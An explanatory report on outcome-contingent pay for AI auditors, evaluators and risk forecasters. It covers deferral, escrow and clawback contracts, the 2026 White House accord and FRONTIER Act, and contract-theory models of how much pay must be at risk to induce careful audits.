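# Outcome-contingent pay for AI auditors, evaluators and risk forecasters

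## How AI assessors are paid now, and what deferral, escrow and clawback mean

Outcome-contingent pay depends on whether later events bear out a judgement. Banks and listed companies already use versions of it for managers, paying part of a bonus years later or taking it back if the profits it was based on turn out to be false. In AI, it could apply to assessors, the people who judge whether a system is safe or how large a risk it poses. Auditors check a company's claims and practices against a standard. Evaluators measure what a model can do and what it tends to do. Forecasters put probabilities on future events, such as an AI-caused disaster before 2040. These assessors are usually paid long before anyone can tell whether they were right.

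Suppose an auditor examines a new model in late 2026 and reports in January 2027 that its safeguards against use in cyberattacks are adequate. The developer pays the $1 million fee within weeks. In January 2030 a criminal group gets past those safeguards by a method that another month of testing would probably have found. By then the auditor has spent the fee on salaries, and the contract gives no one a claim on it. The auditor may still face a lawsuit or damage to its reputation. But it received the same fee as it would have for a thorough audit, and it made more profit because the shallow audit cost less to carry out.

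### Who pays assessors today

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, surveyed the field as of December 2025. Several contributors work for assessment organisations, so the survey is well informed but not fully impartial. They estimate that a few hundred full-time staff specialise in assessing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. Two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, employ 21 to 50 people and about 15 to 20 people respectively. Such organisations generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from the AI companies. Government institutes are publicly funded. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart has a good deal less.

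An evaluator can lose access to models as well as money. Developers submit to outside testing voluntarily and largely set its terms in confidential, individually negotiated contracts. An evaluator who wants to test the next model therefore has to stay on good terms with its developer, and Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure to soften findings or keep quiet about them. Evaluators who take no company money also face this pressure, and changing the terms of a fee would not help them.

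Forecasters depend less on the companies. Some draw salaries from research organisations, some work on grants, and others compete for prizes in tournaments. Salaries and grants pay the same whether a forecast is good or bad. Tournament prizes can depend on accuracy because organisers can score the entries once the answer is known, but this is simple only for questions that settle within a year or two.

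### The White House accord and the price of an audit

Demand for auditors is about to rise. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control: the developer's own monitoring of its models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The pledge remains voluntary, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing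 their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026) makes this criticism in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would presumably gain from stricter entry rules, but the criticism is fair. These omissions leave each developer free to pick its auditor and settle the fee in private. This arrangement is usually called auditee-pays, and credit rating agencies worked under it when they rated their own customers' bonds.

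Prices are still guesswork. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and estimate the cost of each "with very high uncertainty". A first-level audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000. The auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, works mostly through the developer's software interface and takes many of the company's statements on trust. At the second level, which might cost $1 million or more, the auditor spends months, interviews staff, sees internal documents and repeats a sample of the company's own tests. The two highest levels involve continuous oversight and could cost several million dollars a year, but the third looks very difficult today and the fourth infeasible. Even the larger sums are small for a developer that spends billions on AI, but the size and timing of a single second-level fee matter a great deal to a non-profit with fewer than 20 staff.

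The same paper offers only some principles on how to pay auditors. It says payment should not depend on the audit's result, but that this alone is too weak because an auditor may still expect more work after a favourable finding. From the third level upward, it calls for someone other than the audited company to pay, and lists insurers, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes sectors and an industry levy as possible sources. It recommends none of these because it found little evidence on how well any of them works, and it calls for urgent research, with progress by the end of 2026. All of these options change who pays. When and on what condition the auditor is paid is a separate choice, and a regulator's pool could hold back part of a fee as easily as a developer could.

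### Licensed private verifiers

Some legislators want a stronger arrangement, in which a government licenses private verifiers and can revoke their licences. The federal version is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July with co-sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to House committees on 23 July. It was still pending there in September. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

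The duties grow with the size of the developer. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the thresholds, counted over three years:

- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending would need a yearly independent audit of whether it keeps to its own published safety framework.
- A developer above $5 billion in revenue, with at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to retain a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. A verifier who concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

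Under this bill, the developer may pay the auditor for the yearly audit, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. A fee the developer still owes is arguably such an interest, so any arrangement to delay part of the auditor's pay would need careful drafting.

The bill would make a verifier's licence, but not its pay, depend on outcomes. This comes close to outcome-contingent pay, because a verifier that loses its licence loses all its future fees from this work. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had passed turned out to fall short of acceptable risk mitigation. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. Fathom, an organisation that favours licensed verifiers, welcomed the bill and called for verifiers "accountable for real-world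 outcomes".

State legislators have tried the same model with less success. California's SB 813 failed, and Connecticut has settled for a pilot. If the federal bill passed, states could not impose new duties on AI developers in this area.

### One fee under four arrangements

Suppose the auditor with the $1 million fee agrees with the developer to put $400,000 of it at risk until January 2031.

Under **deferral**, the developer pays $600,000 in January 2027 and promises to pay the other $400,000 in January 2031 if no specified failure has occurred by then. Because the failure occurs in January 2030, the auditor receives only the first $600,000.

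**Malus** is the developer's cancellation of some or all of the money it has promised but not yet paid. For example, a contract might let a panel cut the $400,000 to $150,000, rather than to zero, if the developer had withheld records that would have exposed the fault.

With **escrow**, the developer pays the full $1 million in January 2027. The auditor receives $600,000, and a neutral third party, such as a bank, holds the other $400,000 until the release condition is met or fails.

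A **clawback** starts from full payment. The auditor has its million in January 2027 and must hand $400,000 back in 2030.

If the whole $400,000 is lost, the auditor ends up with $600,000 under any of these contracts, but the contracts differ in who holds the money until then. Under plain deferral, the developer owes the auditor money for four years, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the company it judges solvent and friendly. The developer also saves $400,000 when its own model fails. Escrow removes the auditor's dependence on the developer's solvency, and the contract can send any forfeited money to victims or to further audits instead of back to the developer. But the auditor still has to pay its staff out of $600,000, which a small non-profit may be unable to do. A clawback is the easiest arrangement for such an organisation to manage, but it is also the hardest to enforce, because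 someone has to recover money that the auditor may no longer have. The same arrangements would work for a forecaster's grant or an evaluator's bonus.

### Paying for the verdict and paying for the outcome

Suppose instead that the developer offers $1 million for a pass and $700,000 for a fail. This is verdict-contingent pay, because the amount depends on which verdict the auditor gives, and the auditor knows what each verdict pays when signing. Professional rules widely forbid it for auditors. Outcome-contingent pay depends on whether the verdict turns out to be right, which nobody knows when the auditor signs.

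The distinction is less clear when only one kind of mistake costs the auditor money. An auditor makes a **false pass** by clearing an unsafe system and a **false alarm** by condemning a safe one. Under the contracts above, the auditor loses money only for a false pass. If the auditor condemns the model and the developer shelves it, no failure can occur and the auditor is sure to receive the $400,000. An auditor who sees a 5 percent chance of failure before 2031 therefore expects $980,000 for passing the model ($600,000 plus 95 percent of $400,000) and $1 million for condemning it. This $20,000 incentive to condemn the model is small compared with next year's fee, which the developer can take elsewhere, but it grows with the risk of failure and the sum held back. Penalizing false alarms as well would be difficult, because nobody can observe how a shelved model would have behaved.

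The licence clause in the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives also gives verifiers a reason to list every conceivable weakness and recommend a fix for each, because doing so is their best defence against losing their licence.

### Triggers, horizons and the limit on losses

All these contracts need a **trigger**, an event defined in advance that releases, cancels or recovers the pay. The FRONTIER Act's definitions show how hard it is to choose one. The bill defines catastrophic risks in terms of single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. Such incidents would be hard to miss, but they are so rare that most careless auditors would never face one. The bill's "critical safety incidents" also include theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) and loss of control over a model. These may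 well happen more often, but the developer will often be the first to know and has reason not to report them. Revocation of a verifier's licence depends instead on an official finding that mitigation fell short. The bill's test for this is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so officials could make the finding without any accident, or decline to make it after one.

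The trigger must also be an event that would contradict the auditor's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for a first-level audit is that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That would remain true whatever happened in 2030, so an auditor with $400,000 at stake would have good reason to prefer such wording. Developers also keep changing their systems, for example by relaxing a filter, adding a tool or retraining the model, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. After the 2030 attack, somebody would have to establish that the version the auditor tested already had the fault.

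The **resolution horizon** is the time between a judgement and the moment its correctness can be settled. It was three years for the auditor in the example and is more than thirteen for a forecast made today about 2040. The horizon for a pass is asymmetric, because one failure can refute it at once, while years without failure only make it more plausible. It may never be possible to settle whether a single probability was correct. If an event with a forecast probability of 5 percent happens, the forecaster may have been wrong, or may have been right about an unlikely event.

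**Limited liability** means that an assessor cannot lose more than it owns, however large the harm. An auditor with a $1 million fee and $2 million in reserves can lose at most $3 million. If it misses a failure that does $1 billion of damage, forfeiting the fee covers 0.1% of the damage, and bankruptcy covers 0.3%. Unless an insurer or other guarantor is liable for the rest, an auditor deciding whether to test for another month has no more financial reason to prevent a $1 billion failure than a $3 million one.

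## Contract theory: how much pay must be at risk, and for how long

The quality of an audit depends on the auditor's effort, which the buyer cannot easily observe. Economists call this problem moral hazard. They use contract theory to find payments that would make careful work the auditor's most profitable choice. The models ignore professional pride and assume that people weigh their expected gains correctly, so they poorly predict how any particular auditor would behave. But they show roughly how much money a contract would have to put at risk and how long the contract would have to hold it.

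### A rating agency with hidden effort

Kashyap and Kovrijnykh (2013), in *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?*, model a credit rating agency whose position resembles an AI auditor's. A firm needs investors' money for a project that is either good or bad. Nobody, including the firm, knows which, but everyone agrees that it is good with probability γ. A good project succeeds with probability pg and a bad one with the lower probability pb, and only good projects are worth financing. The agency investigates, receives a high or low signal, and publishes it as its rating. The signal is correct with probability ½ + e, where e is the agency's effort, so a rating made with no effort is no better than a coin toss. Each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, and no amount of effort makes the rating certain to be correct.

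Investors finance the project only if it gets a high rating, so the contract can set a different fee for each of three outcomes: a high rating followed by success, a high rating followed by failure, and a low rating. No fee can be negative, because the agency has limited liability.

A flat fee paid in advance induces no effort in this model, because the agency keeps the money whether it investigates or tosses a coin, and investigating takes more work. To induce effort, the fee has to depend on something that effort makes more likely. The table shows how the odds change when the agency moves from a coin toss to 80 percent accuracy. It uses the success rates from Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's numerical example, 90 percent for good projects and 30 percent for bad ones.

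| Outcome | 60% of projects good: coin toss | 60% good: 80% accurate | 20% of projects good: coin toss | 20% good: 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High rating, then success | 33.0% | 45.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| High rating, then failure | 17.0% | 10.4% | 29.0% | 12.8% |
| Low rating, no project | 50.0% | 44.0% | 50.0% | 68.0% |

When 60 percent of projects are good, effort raises the chance of only one outcome, a high rating followed by success, so the whole fee should go there. When 20 percent are good, the low rating is the better sign of effort. Proposition 1 of the paper makes this general. The best contract pays only for the outcome whose probability effort raises by the largest proportion. The two candidates tie when pg × γ² = pb × (1 − γ)², which puts the cutoff at

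γ̂ = 1/(1+√(pg/pb))

Above the cutoff, the agency earns a fee only for a high rating followed by success; below it, only for a low rating. The cutoff is 0.37 in the example. For an AI audit, it would be about 0.49 if safe models never caused a serious incident within five years and 5 percent of unsafe ones did. A customer who thinks most models are safe should therefore pay the auditor only for passing a model that then goes five years without a serious incident.

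The agency earns nothing when a project it rated highly fails, whatever the share of good projects. Bad projects fail more often than good ones, and a careful agency would have given more of them a low rating, so failure after a high rating is always weaker evidence of effort than success after one. A dollar paid after such a failure would induce more effort if it were added to the reward for success.

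### Honest reports and unseen false alarms

So far the agency has had to publish whatever signal it received. If it can lie, paying only for high ratings followed by success rewards it for skipping the work. With 60 percent of projects good, an agency that rated everything high without doing any work would collect its fee 66 percent of the time, against 45.6 percent for an honest agency with 80 percent accuracy. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh show that the contract must then pay for low ratings too, though still nothing for a high rating followed by failure. In this example, the fee for a low rating has to be between about 46 and 81 percent of the fee for a successful high rating. With a smaller fee the agency does better by rating every project high without examining it, and with a larger one by rating every project low. The cost of the work narrows the range further.

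The fee for a low rating cannot depend on whether the rating was right, because no one sees how a rejected project, or a shelved AI model, would have performed. The contract model understates this problem by assuming that the same effort reduces wrongly high and wrongly low ratings equally. A real auditor can become stricter without becoming more accurate, and a high fee for low ratings would reward that.

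Setting fees within the range for honest work also requires knowing what the work costs. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh consider a new kind of security that turns out to be harder to rate than the contract assumed. Honest effort then pays less than one of the shortcuts, so the agency does best to stop investigating and give every project the same rating, which is the high one whenever γ is above the cutoff. AI auditors would face this risk with each new type of model, since neither side can know in advance how many weeks of testing it needs. Raising the fees to match the higher cost helps, but even then the best contract produces less accurate ratings than it would for a familiar product.

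### Why customers buy too little care

Even the best contract in the model produces less effort from the agency than would be ideal, because the agency has limited liability. A fee large enough to produce the ideal effort would leave the firm with a loss. If the agency could lose its own money, the firm could sell it the project, and the agency would then put in the ideal effort. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh dismiss this as a practical policy because agencies rate trillions of dollars' worth of securities and would need implausible wealth to share in the losses.

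Within these limits, accuracy rises with the agency's profits, so competition can reduce it. When several agencies bid for a firm's business, fees fall and the agencies put in less effort. If this carries over to AI, developers that choose among rival auditors on price will get cheaper but less careful audits.

Who orders the rating also matters. A firm that could raise money without a rating will not pay much for one, so it gets a less accurate rating than a planner concerned with everyone's welfare would buy. Investors who order the rating buy more accuracy than the firm does, but they also order ratings that are not worth their cost. If they cannot keep a rating private, each waits for another to pay and nobody buys one. A developer that may release its model without an audit is in the same position as the firm, and holding back part of the auditor's fee would not make the developer want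 a better audit.

### Reputation as an unwritten contingent fee

Real rating agencies charge flat fees, and Kashyap and Kovrijnykh do not propose to change that. They use the contingent fees in their model as a simplified way to represent reputation. In a multi-period version, the agency collects a flat fee at the start of every period, but the fee it can charge next time depends on how its earlier ratings turned out. The equation that determines its effort has the same form, with discounted future profits in place of contingent fees. An agency that expects to lose $1 million of future profit after an exposed mistake has the same reason to work carefully as one that would forfeit $1 million held in escrow.

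Reputation can motivate a rating agency to be accurate only if customers see the outcome while the agency still wants their business, and only if they will pay more for accuracy. In the model they will, because investors charge lower interest when ratings are more reliable. An AI developer looking for an easy pass might instead avoid the auditor with the best record. The number of clients also matters, because a large audit firm that distorts its findings for one client risks its fees from all the others. A small evaluator with two or three developers as customers has little other business to protect, and may lose more by offending one of them than by missing a fault that appears years later.

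### Slow to admit mistakes

In a two-period version of the model, the same project needs funding twice, and the agency rates it before each round but collects all its fees at the end. If the first rating was high and the project then failed, investors want a careful second rating, which usually requires rewarding the agency for a downgrade. Unless almost every project is good, promising this reward reduces the agency's effort on the first rating, because it loses less from a mistake that it can later be paid to correct.

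As a compromise, the best contract pays less for the downgrade than investors would choose at that point, or in some cases pays the agency only if it repeats its high rating and the project then succeeds. In both cases the agency investigates too little the second time and leaves too many bad projects with a high rating. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh stress that the agency is slow to downgrade even under the best available contract, so poor drafting is not the cause.

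An AI auditor whose fee is held in escrow would be in a similar position after the first signs of trouble. Withdrawing its pass might protect the public, but the auditor could lose the fee. Having a different assessor do the second review would probably ease the problem, since that assessor would have no earlier verdict to defend. The model has only one agency, so it cannot be used to test this.

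### How long to hold the money

Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's basic model leaves out timing. The project succeeds or fails, and the agency collects its fee. *Only Time Will Tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) studies when to pay someone who takes a single hidden action whose effects emerge over years. Waiting gives the customer more information about whether the work was careful, but it is costly because the person who did the work discounts future money more heavily than the customer does. An auditor that borrows at 12 percent to pay its staff, while its withheld pay earns 4 percent in an account, loses about 8 percent a year on the withheld amount.

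They measure the information with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a given record is after careless work and after careful work. If the only news that can arrive is a failure, the most favourable record at any date is a clean one. Its informativeness is

I = 1 − (probability of a clean record after careless work ÷ probability of a clean record after careful work)

Informativeness is 0 if a careless auditor is as likely as a careful one to have a clean record, and 1 if a careless auditor could never have a clean record. It cannot fall over time, because the customer can always ignore later news.

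For careful work to be worthwhile, the auditor must value the contingent pay at no less than the extra cost of care divided by I. If care costs an extra $200,000 and I is 0.5, contingent pay worth $400,000 is enough. If I is 0.01, the pay must be worth $20 million.

The customer should delay payment as long as informativeness grows faster, in percentage terms, than the cost of the auditor's impatience. When failures are rare and equally likely every year, informativeness grows roughly in proportion to time, and the best wait in years is 1 divided by the gap between the auditor's and the customer's annual discount rates. A gap of 8 percentage points gives 12.5 years, and a gap of 20 points gives five. An auditor short of cash should therefore get its money sooner, even though the customer will know less by then.

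The wait is also shorter when the auditor could earn a good deal elsewhere. The customer then has to offer a larger package anyway, and a larger package gives enough incentive with less information. The wait gets longer if the extra cost of careful work rises.

These results assume an auditor who cares only about average earnings, and the contracts they produce pay everything at one date, or at most two, and nothing after a bad record. A small non-profit that could not survive the loss is closer to the risk-averse case, which Hoffmann and colleagues also work out. In that case the contract spreads payments over many dates and records, and the auditor needs a better record to earn the same sum as time passes. A late failure need not cancel all the pay, because a fault that surfaces after ten clean years is weaker evidence of carelessness than one that surfaces in the first month.

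All of this depends on both sides keeping to the contract. Once the audit is over, deferring the pay can no longer affect the auditor's effort, and both sides would prefer $300,000 paid today to $400,000 paid in four years. But an auditor who expects such a settlement has much less reason to work carefully. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp assume that the customer can commit to the contract, and they note in their 2017 draft that there would otherwise be room for renegotiation. An escrow agent could provide that commitment if the release terms prevented the two parties from agreeing between themselves to settle early.

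*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) applies similar mathematics to AI subscriptions and pay-as-you-go access, where the customer cannot see how much effort the provider put into an answer and may stop at any moment. The best contracts again depend on likelihood ratios, but in a running form that remains valid whenever the customer stops. The work of a verifier with continuous access to a developer's records would also have no natural end date, so this kind of contract may suit it better than one with a single payment in a fixed year.

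### How large the stake would have to be

The following figures are illustrative and do not estimate the risk of any real system. Careful work costs an auditor $200,000 more than careless work. Ten percent of systems are unsafe. A careless auditor detects 20 percent of the unsafe systems, and a careful auditor detects 80 percent. A missed fault has a 5 percent chance of causing a visible failure within five years, and the auditor forfeits its stake if it does.

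The chance of forfeiting is the share of unsafe systems, times the share the auditor misses, times the chance that a missed fault shows:

- careless work: 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.004
- careful work: 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001

Care reduces the chance of a trigger by 0.003. To justify spending $200,000 on care, the auditor must have at least $200,000 ÷ 0.003 at risk, or about $67 million. If the money sits in escrow for five years earning 4 percent and the auditor discounts at 12 percent, each dollar deposited is worth 69 cents to the auditor today, and the required stake rises to about $97 million.

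These sums are far larger than the fees now under discussion. Holding back $400,000 of a $1 million fee, with the same 0.003, would justify only $1,200 of extra care. For reputation alone to provide enough incentive, an auditor that makes $200,000 of profit on each audit would need to fear losing the profit from more than 300 future audits.

The money at risk can come from the customer or the auditor. If the customer offers $67 million as a reward for a clean record, even a careless auditor collects it 99.6 percent of the time, so the customer spends about $67 million to obtain $200,000 of work. If the auditor puts up the money, a careful one expects to forfeit only about $67,000. But locking up the required $97 million for five years at these interest rates costs the auditor about $30 million in today's money, and few buyers would pay an audit fee that covered this.

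Waiting longer helps only a little. If a missed fault is equally likely to show in every year, the best date is about 12.5 years away, and the stake at that date is still about $70 million. After that, the auditor's impatience outweighs the benefit of extra information.

An earlier and more frequent trigger helps far more. In the table below, the proxy outcome is a second test within a year that finds half of the faults the first auditor missed.

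| Trigger | Chance of forfeiting, careless work | Chance of forfeiting, careful work | Stake, ignoring the wait | Stake, counting the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible failure within five years; 10% of systems unsafe | 0.4% | 0.1% | $67 million | $97 million |
| Second test within a year; faults in 10% of systems | 4% | 1% | $6.7 million | $7.2 million |
| Second test within a year; faults in 50% of systems | 20% | 5% | $1.3 million | $1.4 million |

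The last row assumes that the second test also counts lesser faults, which are more common than dangerous ones. This lowers the stake to about $1.4 million, which is still more than the $1 million fee, although an auditor with some reserves could manage it. A careful auditor would forfeit the stake 5 percent of the time, so its fee would have to cover an expected loss of about $70,000. If the customer can afford to retest only one system in four, chosen at random, the stake goes back up to about $5.7 million.

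Tying pay to the proxy also gives the auditor a reason to find whatever the second tester is likely to find. This makes dangerous failures less likely only if the same care also uncovers the faults that cause them. But the arithmetic favours proxies so strongly that an imperfect one may well induce more care than a perfect trigger that almost never occurs.

### When a law requires the wait

A legislature could require AI auditors to wait for part of their pay, as financial regulators already do for some bankers. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2022) explains how such a rule can backfire. In the paper's model, shareholders hire a bank manager whose unobserved care affects how long the bank survives. Taxpayers guarantee part of the bank's debt, so shareholders want less care than society does and write the manager's contract accordingly. A regulator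 then sets a minimum wait for bonuses, but the shareholders can still change the size of the bonus and the fixed salary.

The rule acts as a tax on shareholders that varies with how much care they buy, and it increases care only if it makes low care relatively more expensive. A moderate required wait can do this if shareholders who want more care would delay bonuses that long anyway, because the rule then adds costs only for those who want less. But more care also requires a bigger bonus, which costs more to delay, and this effect dominates as the required wait grows. If the wait is long enough, shareholders buy less care than they would without the rule, and in the limit they buy none.

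Moderate waits for pay reliably help only when the manager has good job offers elsewhere. Without such offers, the result depends on how quickly evidence of careful work accumulates. If the bank's risk of failure is the same every year, a wait slightly longer than the shareholders would have chosen has no effect on care.

Adding a clawback on bonuses changes nothing in this model, because shareholders already make the bonus conditional on the bank's survival. When the manager has good alternatives and the required wait is long, shareholders move part of the bonus into fixed salary, which the rule does not cover. A clawback that also covers salary would close this gap. The regulator would still need to know how evidence emerges in each kind of job to set the right period.

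A developer that chooses and pays its own auditor, and would not bear all the losses from a disaster, is in much the same position as these shareholders. If a rule deferred 40 percent of every audit fee for ten years, the developer could order a shallower audit with a smaller fee, or move part of the payment into an upfront retainer. It would have less room to do this if a regulator wrote the entire contract, including the scope of the testing. In a 2021 summary of the paper, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp argue for dealing with the cause first, by making bank shareholders put up more of their own capital, with moderate deferral as a supplement where regulators cannot demand enough. The equivalent for AI would be to make developers bear more of the losses their models cause, which would give them their own reasons to want a careful auditor.

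## Models of what a clean record proves

An auditor may go five years without a failure because it tested its clients' systems well, because it was lucky, or because its clients worked safely for reasons of their own. The calculations in the contract theory section held the share of unsafe systems fixed, but companies can change how safely they work once they know who will be checking them. Pay that depends on a clean record can therefore affect the companies as well as the auditor.

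### Bounties and vigilant pay

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models AI companies that race to be first with a new capability. The government requires each company to hire a licensed private regulator, which tries to detect whether the company is neglecting safety. The published version (2024) replaces the regulators with auditors.

Auditors first choose whether to invest in good tools and staff, which lowers their profit by 1 unit. A careful auditor, one that invests, catches an unsafe company with probability 0.6, and a careless one never does. The companies see which kind of auditor they have and then decide whether to cut corners. Cutting corners makes a company faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. A company that is caught has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

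Suppose that unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60 percent risk of disaster, that the prize is worth 100 per period, and that safety costs 1. A company with an unsafe rival and a careless auditor gets 30 by developing unsafely and loses 1 by developing safely. With a careful auditor, it gets about 25 by developing unsafely and 39 by developing safely. Whether these companies develop safely therefore depends on whether the auditor is careful. This holds only in what Bova and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where society would prefer safe development but companies would not choose it without auditing. At this speed advantage, the zone covers disaster risks from about 33 to 78 percent. It widens if a disaster also harms rival companies, and auditing does more good if the public bears part of the damage.

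In Bova and colleagues' model, the government cannot tell careful auditors from careless ones, so a flat subsidy would go to both and change nothing. They compare two other payments, each worth g = 1.2 per company. The government pays a **bounty** only when an auditor catches an unsafe company. It gives **vigilant pay** to every auditor but claws it back from any that missed an unsafe company.

The table gives the auditor's profit in each case. Before any payment, a careful auditor earns r_h = −1 and a careless one r_l = 0. Their chances of catching an unsafe company are p_h = 0.6 and p_l = 0.

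| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, careful auditor | Bounty, careless auditor | Vigilant pay, careful auditor | Vigilant pay, careless auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | r_h = −1 | r_l = 0 | r_h + g = 0.2 | r_l + g = 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | r_h + g·p_h = −0.28 | r_l + g·p_l = 0 | r_h + g·p_h² = −0.57 | r_l + g·p_l² = 0 |
| Safe only under a careful auditor | r_h = −1 | r_l + g·p_l = 0 | r_h + g = 0.2 | r_l + g·p_l² = 0 |

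The squares apparently arise because the companies race in pairs, and an auditor keeps its vigilant pay only if it catches both unsafe companies.

Bounties fail because companies start to behave when a careful auditor arrives (last row), so the auditor has paid for tools that no longer catch anyone. The auditor earns −1 and gives up the investment, and the companies go back to cutting corners. A bounty of 1.2 would not cover the cost of care even if every company were unsafe, since the bounty would have to be more than 1/0.6, or about 1.7. But a larger bounty would not help against companies that adapt, because a careful auditor would still never collect it. If careless auditors caught the occasional offender, a larger bounty would even reward them for staying careless.

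Under vigilant pay, a careful auditor keeps its money when the companies behave. If it expects them to adapt, it compares r_h + g, its profit from care, with r_l + g·p_l², its profit from carelessness. Care pays better if

r_h + g > r_l + g·p_l²

Moving the terms in g to the left gives g(1 − p_l²) > r_l − r_h, and therefore

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²)

With Bova and colleagues' values, the threshold is 1, so a payment of 1.2 is enough. If careless auditors caught half of the unsafe companies, the threshold would rise to 1.33 and 1.2 would be too little.

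Vigilant pay of 1.2 does not work against companies that stay unsafe whoever audits them. A careful auditor then catches both companies only 36 percent of the time, loses its pay otherwise and averages −0.57, so it does better to stop trying. By the formula in the table, care would be worthwhile against such companies only if g exceeded 1/0.36, or about 2.8. In the published appendix a payment of 2 is enough, which would fit a rule that let the auditor keep its money after catching one company instead of both. Bova and colleagues see some merit in the failure, because auditors who cannot deter anyone stop spending money on trying and stop slowing down companies whose risks are low enough for society to accept. That defence is reasonable when the risk is low, but weak if companies ignore auditors out of recklessness.

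When companies are always safe, a careless auditor earns 1.2 and a careful one 0.2. In the simulations, auditors and companies occasionally copy more successful peers, and some auditors become careless while the companies are safe. Unsafe development can then return. Vigilant pay makes careful auditing common in the dilemma zone but never universal. It also reduces risk less with 10 companies than with 50, which matters because only a handful of companies develop frontier AI.

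Bova and colleagues warn against mixing the two payments, based on simulations in which turning 20 percent of the vigilant pay into a bounty destroys careful auditing, while turning 10 percent does little harm. The cause may be arithmetic. Eighty percent of the vigilant pay of 1.2 is 0.96, which is less than the cost of care, while 90 percent is 1.08, which covers it. The result is therefore weak evidence against adding a modest bounty to vigilant pay that is already sufficient. They also warn, more convincingly, that auditors paid for catches may exaggerate or invent them. The model leaves this out, since its auditors never accuse a safe company. They add that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty if it gives high marks mainly to auditors who expose offenders.

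### The government has to discover the misses

The payoffs for vigilant pay assume that the government learns of every unsafe company an auditor missed. If it discovers a miss only with probability d, a careless auditor with adaptable companies keeps its pay with probability 1 − d, and care is worth its cost only if g − 1 > g(1 − d), or g > 1/d. At a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83 percent of misses. If it learned of them only through visible disasters, and 5 percent of misses led to one, the payment would have to exceed 20 times the cost of care. In the contract theory section, rare triggers raised the required stake for the same reason.

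A government that can find five out of six misses must itself be inspecting AI companies closely. Bova and colleagues accept this and describe private auditing as a complement to government monitoring. The government can be slower than the auditor, since it could find the unsafe practice a year later and still take the money back. But it needs the staff and access to look for unsafe practices before they cause an accident.

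Even with perfect monitoring, some clean records would be impossible to interpret. If a careful auditor's clients behave because they fear detection, and a careless auditor's clients would have behaved anyway, neither auditor catches or misses anything, and both receive the same payment. To tell them apart, the government would have to look at how they tested.

### Copying a good record

Investors face a similar problem with hedge funds, which often publish their returns but not their methods. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) ask whether any fee could attract skilled managers and keep out unskilled ones.

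Foster and Young illustrate the difficulty with a manager called Oz, who starts with $100 million and has no talent for investing. Oz sells contracts at their fair price of $100,000. Each pays the buyer $1 million if an event with a 10 percent probability, such as a large rise in the stock market, happens within the year. He puts the fund and the proceeds into government bonds at 4 percent, which is enough to cover 111 contracts. In nine years out of ten the event does not happen, and the fund reports a return of 15.5 percent. When it does, the buyers take almost everything. Oz has a 59 percent chance of getting through five years without a crash, and his expected fees for those years exceed $19 million.

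Their theorem generalises the trick. An unskilled manager can beat a benchmark by the factors x₁, x₂, … in successive years with a probability of at least 1 divided by the product of those factors. Beating it by 10 percent every year for ten years multiplies the fund's value relative to the benchmark by 2.59, so an unskilled manager can produce that record with a probability of 1/2.59, or 38.6 percent, without knowing how a skilled manager would have earned the same returns. If the contract has no penalties, the unskilled manager's expected fees, as a share of the fund's expected value, are at least as high as the skilled manager's.

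Postponing the bonus does not solve this. Suppose a $100 million fund pays its performance bonus only after ten years. If the mimic's fund survives, its false profits have compounded and the bonus is about $43 million. The chance of survival is 38.6 percent, so the bonus is worth about $17 million on average, plus the management fees along the way. (The 2008 draft gives $43 million as the expected bonus, but that is the bonus if the fund survives.) Requiring managers to invest in their own funds does not work either, since mimics lose nothing on average by holding a share of a fund that trades at fair prices.

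In this setting, any penalty deposit held in escrow that is large enough to deter a risk-neutral mimic also deters a skilled manager. Suppose a manager deposits an amount δ, a skilled manager can multiply money by a factor X relative to the benchmark, and the fee for doing so is φ. The skilled manager could have gained δ(X − 1) by investing the deposit privately, so the fee has to exceed that. The mimic earns the fee with probability 1/X and otherwise loses the deposit, so the gamble is worth taking if φ/X > δ(1 − 1/X). Multiplying both sides by X gives φ > δ(X − 1), which is the same condition as the skilled manager's.

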